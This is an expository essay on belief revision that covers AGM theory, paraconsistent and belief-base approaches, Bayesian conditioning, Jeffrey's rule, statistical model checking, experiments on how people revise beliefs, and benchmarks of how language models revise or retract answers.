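The success postulate requires a person to accept any new information, however strong their reasons for doubting it. Perlis calls this the "recency-prejudice" and thinks it has little to do with everyday reasoning. In one of his examples, a man thinks he sees his wife drive past in her car, although he knows the car is at the garage. He stares, notices that the number plate is different, and keeps his old belief. In another, someone reads that astronomers have found a wobble in the orbit of the first planet, Mars. The reader accepts most of the report but rejects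 the name Mars, because the first planet is Mercury.

A defender of AGM can answer that deciding whether to believe a report comes before revision. A user who is unsure about the black bird can add "the bird looks black" instead of "the bird is black", which is compatible with the bird being a white swan covered in soot. This answer is fair, but it means that the theory doesn't address much of the difficulty.

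Logicians have therefore designed non-prioritised revision, in which new information isn't always accepted. In credibility-limited revision, a person's beliefs change only if the input is among the statements they regard as credible. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts it. In semi-revision, the person adds the new statement to the old ones and then restores consistency by giving up either the new statement or some of the old ones. Selective revision lets them accept part of the input, as the reader of the article about Mars did. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) examines how different kinds of ordering affect what such methods do.

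These methods answer Perlis's objection to Success. But the man in the first example rejected what he saw by checking the number plate, not by consulting a fixed list of credible statements. A theory that takes the beliefs and the input as given can represent the outcome of that check, but it does not include a rule for making such checks.

### Beliefs that are already inconsistent

AGM treats all cases of revising already contradictory beliefs alike, because classical logic has only one inconsistent belief set, the set of all statements. Someone whose address book lists two different birthdays for the same person therefore has the same belief set as someone whose set theory contains Russell's paradox. *Paradeduction in Axiomatic Formal Systems* (2017) objects that nobody can then locate the source of the inconsistency, which makes contraction somewhat arbitrary.

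Under the Consistency postulate, if a person with an inconsistent belief set learns that it is raining, the revised set must be consistent. Everyone with inconsistent beliefs starts from the same set, so the result can depend only on the new statement. The owner of the address book and the set theorist would therefore end up believing the same things. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, by Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern, treats this "escape" from inconsistency as a problem with the postulates.

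The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others respond by instead revising a belief base, which contains only the statements that a person holds independently. The person's other beliefs follow from the base and are lost when the statements supporting them are removed. Inconsistent bases can still differ from one another, so a person can look for the smallest sets of statements that produce the contradiction and remove at least one statement from each. These sets correspond to the conflict sets in a faulty circuit. A person can also add the new statement first and remove others afterwards, which is impossible with belief sets.

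Bases also record why people believe things. Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are the same. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

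The drawback is that the result depends on how people write their beliefs down. If Abe had stored "the party will support the subsidy and Ms Smith will vote for it" as one statement, he would have lost both parts when he gave it up. That is a fault only if the wording does not reflect his reasons.

Other logicians keep belief sets but replace classical logic. In *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024) use a logic of formal inconsistency, which marks certain statements as free of contradiction. In an earlier system of this kind, a person strongly accepts a statement if they believe it and believe it is free of contradiction. They cannot give it up until they remove the mark. This protects some beliefs completely but does not rank the rest. A ranking was hard to define because, in most of these logics, replacing part of a statement with a logically equivalent part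 can change what follows from the statement. Coniglio and colleagues add rules that prevent this, which lets them define entrenchment much as Gärdenfors did.

*The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) goes further and suggests that tolerating local contradictions can take fewer resources than revising beliefs, especially when several agents exchange information. This makes sense as long as nobody needs to settle the disputed point. A user whose database lists the bird as both white and not white can keep answering questions about Sweden, but to describe the bird's color, they still have to find out which statement is false.

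### Where the ranking comes from

In the swan example, the ranking alone determined which belief to give up, and the example simply supplied that ranking. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that AGM needs such preferences but gives little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. They also point out that exact revision can take a lot of computation, since it is coNP-complete in the worst case, like the AR policy for databases.

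One reply is that a theory of revision need not supply the ranking of beliefs, just as logic need not supply true premises. Gärdenfors did, however, propose that people should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, which usually means keeping a law of nature and giving up a statement about a single fact.

This criterion measures usefulness, and a useful belief can be false. Someone using it would tend to keep "all European swans are white" and reject the bird's label. But black swans that escaped from captivity now breed in several European countries, so the label may well be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that research on belief revision focuses on consistency rather than truth. A person who ranks beliefs badly can follow every postulate and still replace a true belief with a false one.

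Later revisions need a ranking too. The user may learn tomorrow that the bird is covered in soot, but AGM describes only one change and supplies no new ranking for the next. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed ranking complete descriptions of how things might be. When a person learns p, the descriptions in which p is true keep their order among themselves, and so do those in which p is false, but a description in one group can move above or below a description in the other. Logicians have suggested many ways to reorder the descriptions and disagree widely about which are right.

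Ranking beliefs by credence doesn't satisfy the conditions on entrenchment. If P and Q are independent and each has a credence of 0.9, "P and Q" has a credence of 0.81, which is lower than either, but entrenchment requires "P and Q" to rank level with the less entrenched of the two. Someone who wants to use credences may do better to revise them directly.

### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

A person with credences can revise them together instead of giving up one statement and keeping the rest. The usual method is conditioning, which is Bayes's rule applied to every possibility at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, the person sets their credence in each possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

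Suppose that the user is certain that Sweden is in Europe and that the bird is either black or white, and starts with the credences in the first column:

| Possibility | Before looking | After learning that it is black | After a glimpse at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four statements are true; the bird is white | 0.900 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Some European swans are not white; this bird is white | 0.048 | 0 | 0.0100 |
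| The bird is not Swedish or not a swan; it is white | 0.012 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Some European swans are not white; this bird is black | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.4000 |
| The bird is not Swedish; it is black | 0.015 | 0.375 | 0.3000 |
| The bird is not a swan; it is black | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.1000 |

The three possibilities with a black bird had a total credence of 0.04, so conditioning multiplies the credence of each by 25. The user's credence that some European swans are not white rises from 0.068 to 0.5, and doubt about the other two statements also grows. The proportions come from the starting credences, so explaining the ranking requires explaining where those credences came from.

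Conditioning raises the credence in the evidence to 1, and no later conditioning can lower it. If the user then washed soot off the bird and found white feathers, they could not condition on "the bird is white", because its credence would be zero. AGM can handle this case because it allows a person to give up any belief except a logical truth.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for evidence that leaves some doubt. If an experience changes the credence in E to q, the new credence in any hypothesis H is

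P(H | E) × q + P(H | not-E) × (1 − q)

where both conditional credences come from before the change. Suppose the user glimpses the bird at dusk and becomes 80% sure that it is black. Their credence that some European swans are not white was 0.5 given a black bird and 0.048/0.96 = 0.05 given a white one. It therefore becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.41. When q is 1, Jeffrey's rule is the same as conditioning.

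According to the philosopher Trpin, a common argument for the rule is that anyone who updates differently is open to a "dynamic" Dutch book, in which the bets are made at different times. The rule does not determine what q should be after a glimpse at dusk.

Neither rule lets a reasoner leave a misspecified model. If the credence in H is 0, then both P(H | E) and P(H | not-E) are 0, and Jeffrey's formula gives 0 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 0. The reasoner who allowed only biases of 0.4 and 0.6 can keep moving credence between those two, but the credence that the coin is fair will stay at 0.

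New theories cause a similar problem for conditioning. When Einstein found that his theory explained Mercury's orbit, astronomers had known the relevant facts for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, but he had made no new observation, so conditioning would not have changed any of his credences. Physicists who had never thought of the theory also had no credence in it to raise.

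### Testing a model and replacing it

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that statisticians should use Bayes's rule inside a model but should not expect it to find the model's faults. They compare the calculation to an agent working for a statistician. The agent is certain that one of the listed hypotheses is exactly true. The statistician knows better, since in social science every model in use is false. The statistician's job is therefore to check the agent's work:

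1. Fit the model to the data with Bayes's rule.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate new data.
3. Compare the simulated data with the real data, and look for patterns the model did not predict.
4. If the differences matter for the purpose at hand, expand or replace the model and start again.

Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states, such as Mississippi, than in rich ones, such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election even this model did not fit, especially when they looked at ethnic groups separately, so they expanded it again. They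 never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

The same procedure helps the reasoner with the coin. Simulations of 10,000 tosses with a 0.6 probability of heads practically never produce as few as the 5,050 heads observed, so the reasoner should drop the list of two hypotheses. A natural replacement allows every probability from 0 to 1 and treats them all as equally likely at first. Given the same tosses, the reasoner then puts about 95% of its credence between 0.495 and 0.515, a range that includes the fair coin's 0.5.

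A check can reveal only the failures it tests for. If the tosses had mostly alternated between heads and tails, the new model would still have predicted the number of heads well. To detect the alternation, the reasoner would have had to check something else, such as the longest run of heads, which is usually about a dozen in 10,000 independent tosses. A failed check also doesn't identify the faulty assumption or supply a better one. The researchers had to come up with the idea of letting the effect of income vary, since they could not have derived it from Bayes's rule.

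*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) traces this approach partly to Popper, who wanted scientists to try hard to refute their theories. Some Bayesians have resisted it. Gelman and Shalizi report meeting statisticians who saw no point in testing Bayesian models because they considered such models subjective by definition. A more serious objection is that replacing a model gives credence to hypotheses that had none, which breaks the rule that credences should change only by conditioning.

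A Bayesian can try to avoid this by reserving some credence for hypotheses not on the list. Suppose the reasoner gives 0.01 to "the coin has some other bias or none" and spreads it evenly over all probabilities of heads. The 10,000 tosses are about 10^78 times as probable on this hypothesis as on a bias of 0.6, so conditioning moves almost all the credence to it. The reasoner needs no check and never breaks the rule.

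This works because the reasoner said in advance what the extra hypothesis predicts. A reserve for "something I have not thought of" gives no definite probability of 5,050 heads, so the reasoner cannot use Bayes's rule to calculate how much the tosses support it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program can express, but no program can carry out the calculation. Reserving credence is still good practice because it keeps people from becoming certain too soon. In any realistic problem they will also need to check the predictions and sometimes invent a new model.

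### How people revise their beliefs

AGM and conditioning are meant as standards, and psychologists have tested whether people's behaviour resembles them. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (1997), Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier gave participants a conditional statement, a statement of fact and the conclusion that followed from them. They then said the conclusion was false and asked participants what they now believed. Giving up either the conditional or the fact would have restored consistency, but participants gave up the conditional more readily. This preference was stronger when the problems had a story than when they used only symbols.

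In the case of the swan, this would mean doubting "all European swans are white" before doubting the label, which is the reverse of Gärdenfors's advice to protect laws. The result suggests that a designer who wants a program to revise its beliefs as people do should not automatically rank general statements highest. It does not refute Gärdenfors, because the participants had only just seen these conditionals and had never used them to explain anything, and people know that everyday generalisations have exceptions.

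Elio and Pelletier also tested whether people change their beliefs as little as possible. They used problems in which the original beliefs and the new information each fit several situations, and compared people's answers with four formal definitions of minimal change. The answers followed none of the four. People preferred to keep only statements whose truth was clear and the same in every situation, even when one of the definitions would have let them keep more.

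Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird offered a different account in *The Need to Explain* (2011). Suppose someone believes that a gun fires whenever its trigger is pulled, then learns that the trigger was pulled and the gun did not fire. The smallest change is to deny the generalisation. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird thought that people would instead look for an explanation, such as somebody having unloaded the gun, and revise their beliefs as a side effect. In a pilot study, participants who were asked what followed from inconsistent statements offered explanations without prompting. In three further experiments, participants chose the most probable option, ranked the options or estimated their probabilities, and each time they judged explanations more probable than such minimal denials.

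Those judgements can break the rules of probability. If the gun being unloaded implies that the generalisation has an exception, that explanation cannot be more probable than the bare statement that there is an exception. But unlike a minimal denial, an explanation helps people decide what to check, in this case whether the gun is loaded.

AGM does not include a step for finding explanations. Under the Levi identity, the revised set contains only what follows from the new statement and the old beliefs that remain, so it can include "The bird escaped from a zoo" only if that follows from them. The program in Gärdenfors's example would need another method to suggest explanations.

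Explaining an inconsistency can also make people worse at detecting it afterwards, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found in a later series of experiments, *Hidden Conflicts* (2012). This matters most when the explanation is wrong, as Le Verrier's was when he proposed an unknown planet near Mercury, because the contradiction is the main sign that something needs investigating.

### How language models revise their answers

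Language models store no list of beliefs that a programmer could revise, so researchers study the models' answers. Developers can try to change those answers permanently by altering the model, which they call editing, or they can give the model new information during a conversation.

Peter Hase and colleagues compared model editing with belief revision in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They trained a small model on partly artificial data about people and places in which some facts made others more or less probable, so they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from each new fact. Editing could make the model accept the new statement, as the Success postulate requires, but the model's probabilities for related statements often failed to change as they should.

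Later editing methods did better. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used implanted facts when answering related questions and held to them when challenged. Models trained on many invented documents that treated the new fact as established often passed these tests, while models whose parameters were edited directly did not. Even with this training, implanted beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

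In 2024, Bryan Wilie and colleagues built Belief-R, a test of belief revision in conversation. Suppose a reader is told that Mary studies late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one to write. The reader will conclude that she studies late. They should become unsure if they then learn that she studies late only if the library stays open, but they should keep their conclusion if they learn instead that she also studies late when she has a textbook to read. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and found that those better at revising their answers were often worse at keeping them when nothing relevant had changed.

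*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar weakness when information is withdrawn instead of added, which is contraction in AGM's terms. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority and the model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement about priority and ask again. The model should keep its answer if B also has the highest score, and change it otherwise.

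They tested ten models with downloadable weights, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on this task and three others. The task called bAbI involves keeping track of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter involve logical inference. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers after the withdrawal, when the models answered directly and when they first wrote out a short reason:

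| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reason | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The 93.1% on the priority task is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ruled out B whenever B lost priority, then picked the best of the others, would be right every time the answer should change and wrong every time it should stay. In some of their written explanations, the models followed this pattern and treated the loss of one reason for an answer as a reason against it. A truth maintenance system avoids this mistake because it records that either the priority or the scores alone can justify choosing B.

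Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped only a little. Across five models that answered directly, it raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Training the models on examples of a task improved their answers on that task much more, but the gains on other tasks were modest and varied. These were small and medium-sized models, and larger ones may do better. Writing out a reason helped on every task when the answer should stay the same, by 12.6 to 27.8 points, but on the priority task the models still abandoned a correct answer about a quarter of the time.
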